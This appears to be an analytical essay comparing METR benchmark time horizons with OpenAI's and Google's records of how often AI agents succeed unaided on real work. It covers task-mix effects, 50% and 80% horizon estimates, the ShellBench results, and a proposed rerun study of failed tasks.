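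Even with the same times and scoring as OpenAI's, METR's suite could produce longer horizons if it contains more of the kinds of work that agents do well. The difference between OpenAI's best and worst kinds of task is equivalent to a 39-fold change in task length, about the same size as Naam's ratios.

OpenAI warns that changes in which tasks people delegate may explain part of the rise in its success rates. Suppose agents do only two kinds of work, and succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If monitoring grows from a fifth of their work to two fifths, their overall success rate rises from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's September report shows notable growth between January and August in monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates. But researchers were also delegating more high-level and long tasks,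 which would tend to lower the average.

Delegation could affect short tasks differently. A researcher may write a less careful request for a job that takes minutes than for one that takes hours, since trying again is easy. Careless requests would lower success on short tasks, which largely determine the 80% horizon.

The company records are good evidence that horizons inferred from benchmarks overstate how far agents get without help in this kind of work, because a gap remains even after the full tenfold correction. They are much weaker evidence that the factor is 33 or 41 rather than, say, 5.

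METR doesn't appear to have replied to Naam, who credits it with understanding the gap and working to improve its tests. Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest results at almost the same time as his post. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, commenting on those results, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and welcomed the move towards testing them.

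### Whether the gap is growing

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend. One can roughly check this from OpenAI's published success rates by assuming typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups of tasks and drawing the kind of curve METR uses through each month's two rates.

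| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon implied by these rates | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon implied by these rates | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is somewhat slower than METR's recent figure of 3.6 months. The implied 80% horizon grew by only 30%, because the odds of success rose more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success against task length. The same four success rates can therefore be read as rapid progress or near stagnation, depending on which success threshold is used.

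The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the data because both groups of tasks are far longer than 16 minutes. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% or 37% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 or 10 minutes respectively, while the 50% horizon would have stayed between 2.1 and 2.3 hours. Records of short tasks would give a more reliable 80% figure than this calculation.

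Some of METR's own evidence suggests that the gap stays constant. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours and author of one of the extrapolations Naam criticizes, notes that models did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original suite but improved on them at a similar rate. If real work followed the same pattern, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about five doublings, or a year and a half at the pace METR has recently measured. However, the pattern may not extend to original research, which is messier than any of the tasks Todd describes.

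### Whether test scores predict useful work

OpenAI's success rates rose over the same seven months as benchmark scores, but this is weak evidence that one predicts the other. Any two quantities that rise over the same period will be correlated, including ones that don't measure agency, such as spending on agents, which also rose.

Comparing companies at the same time avoids that problem. OpenAI has a longer expected horizon than Google (9 hours against 6) and a longer recorded horizon (16 minutes against 9). The two rankings agree, but with only two companies they would agree half the time by chance, and Naam's adjustment of the OpenAI figure may account for part of the difference. A convincing test would need perhaps a dozen models working on the same kinds of job, with the same rules for delegation and success. Evaluators could then check whether a rescaled score predicts unaided success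 better than the original pass rate. They would also need to check whether adding the score to a general capability index improves the prediction, because otherwise the prediction might have little to do with agency.

How often an agent succeeds unaided is also only one measure of its usefulness. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. They value the agents highly despite an 80% horizon of perhaps a quarter of an hour. A researcher who can check the results gets useful work from an agent that often fails. iXBT reports that by mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once.

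### Why a record of failures doesn't explain them

Like a test's pass rate, a success rate on real work doesn't show whether an agent failed because it lacked ability or because it gave up early. On real work, it may also have failed because the researcher left a requirement out of the instructions. Such misunderstandings are more likely on longer tasks, so the fall in success with task length doesn't identify the cause either.

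ShellBench, a new benchmark built using more than 10 million anonymized interactions with AI agents, shows in more detail how agents fail. Agents handle personal tasks in an environment that includes emails, calendars, receipts, outdated information and phishing attempts. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that the best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed fewer than half of the tasks in all three identical runs. In one task, agents overlooked the need to pick up a child from school in 79.5% of cases, and in another they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3%.

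These descriptions are more useful than a pass rate, but they still don't show why an agent failed. An agent that leaves out the school run may have failed to find the calendar entry, or found it and lost track of it while arranging everything else. The scaffold may also be the cause, since GPT-6 Astra did better than Claude Fable 5.2 in one scaffold and worse in another.

No published field study appears to have recorded why agents stopped work or abandoned a goal. A company with records like OpenAI's could start by taking a random sample of failed tasks and restoring the files to their original state. It could then rerun each task in four ways: unchanged, with a clearer request, with the background knowledge an expert would have, and with a prompt to continue whenever the agent tried to stop early. The unchanged runs are needed because some tasks will succeed on a second attempt by chance.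 If 15% of the tasks succeed unchanged, 20% with the prompt to continue and 50% with a clearer request, unclear instructions were a much more common cause of failure than giving up. Running the same tasks on later models would also show whether agents had improved, without the results depending on what researchers chose to delegate that month.
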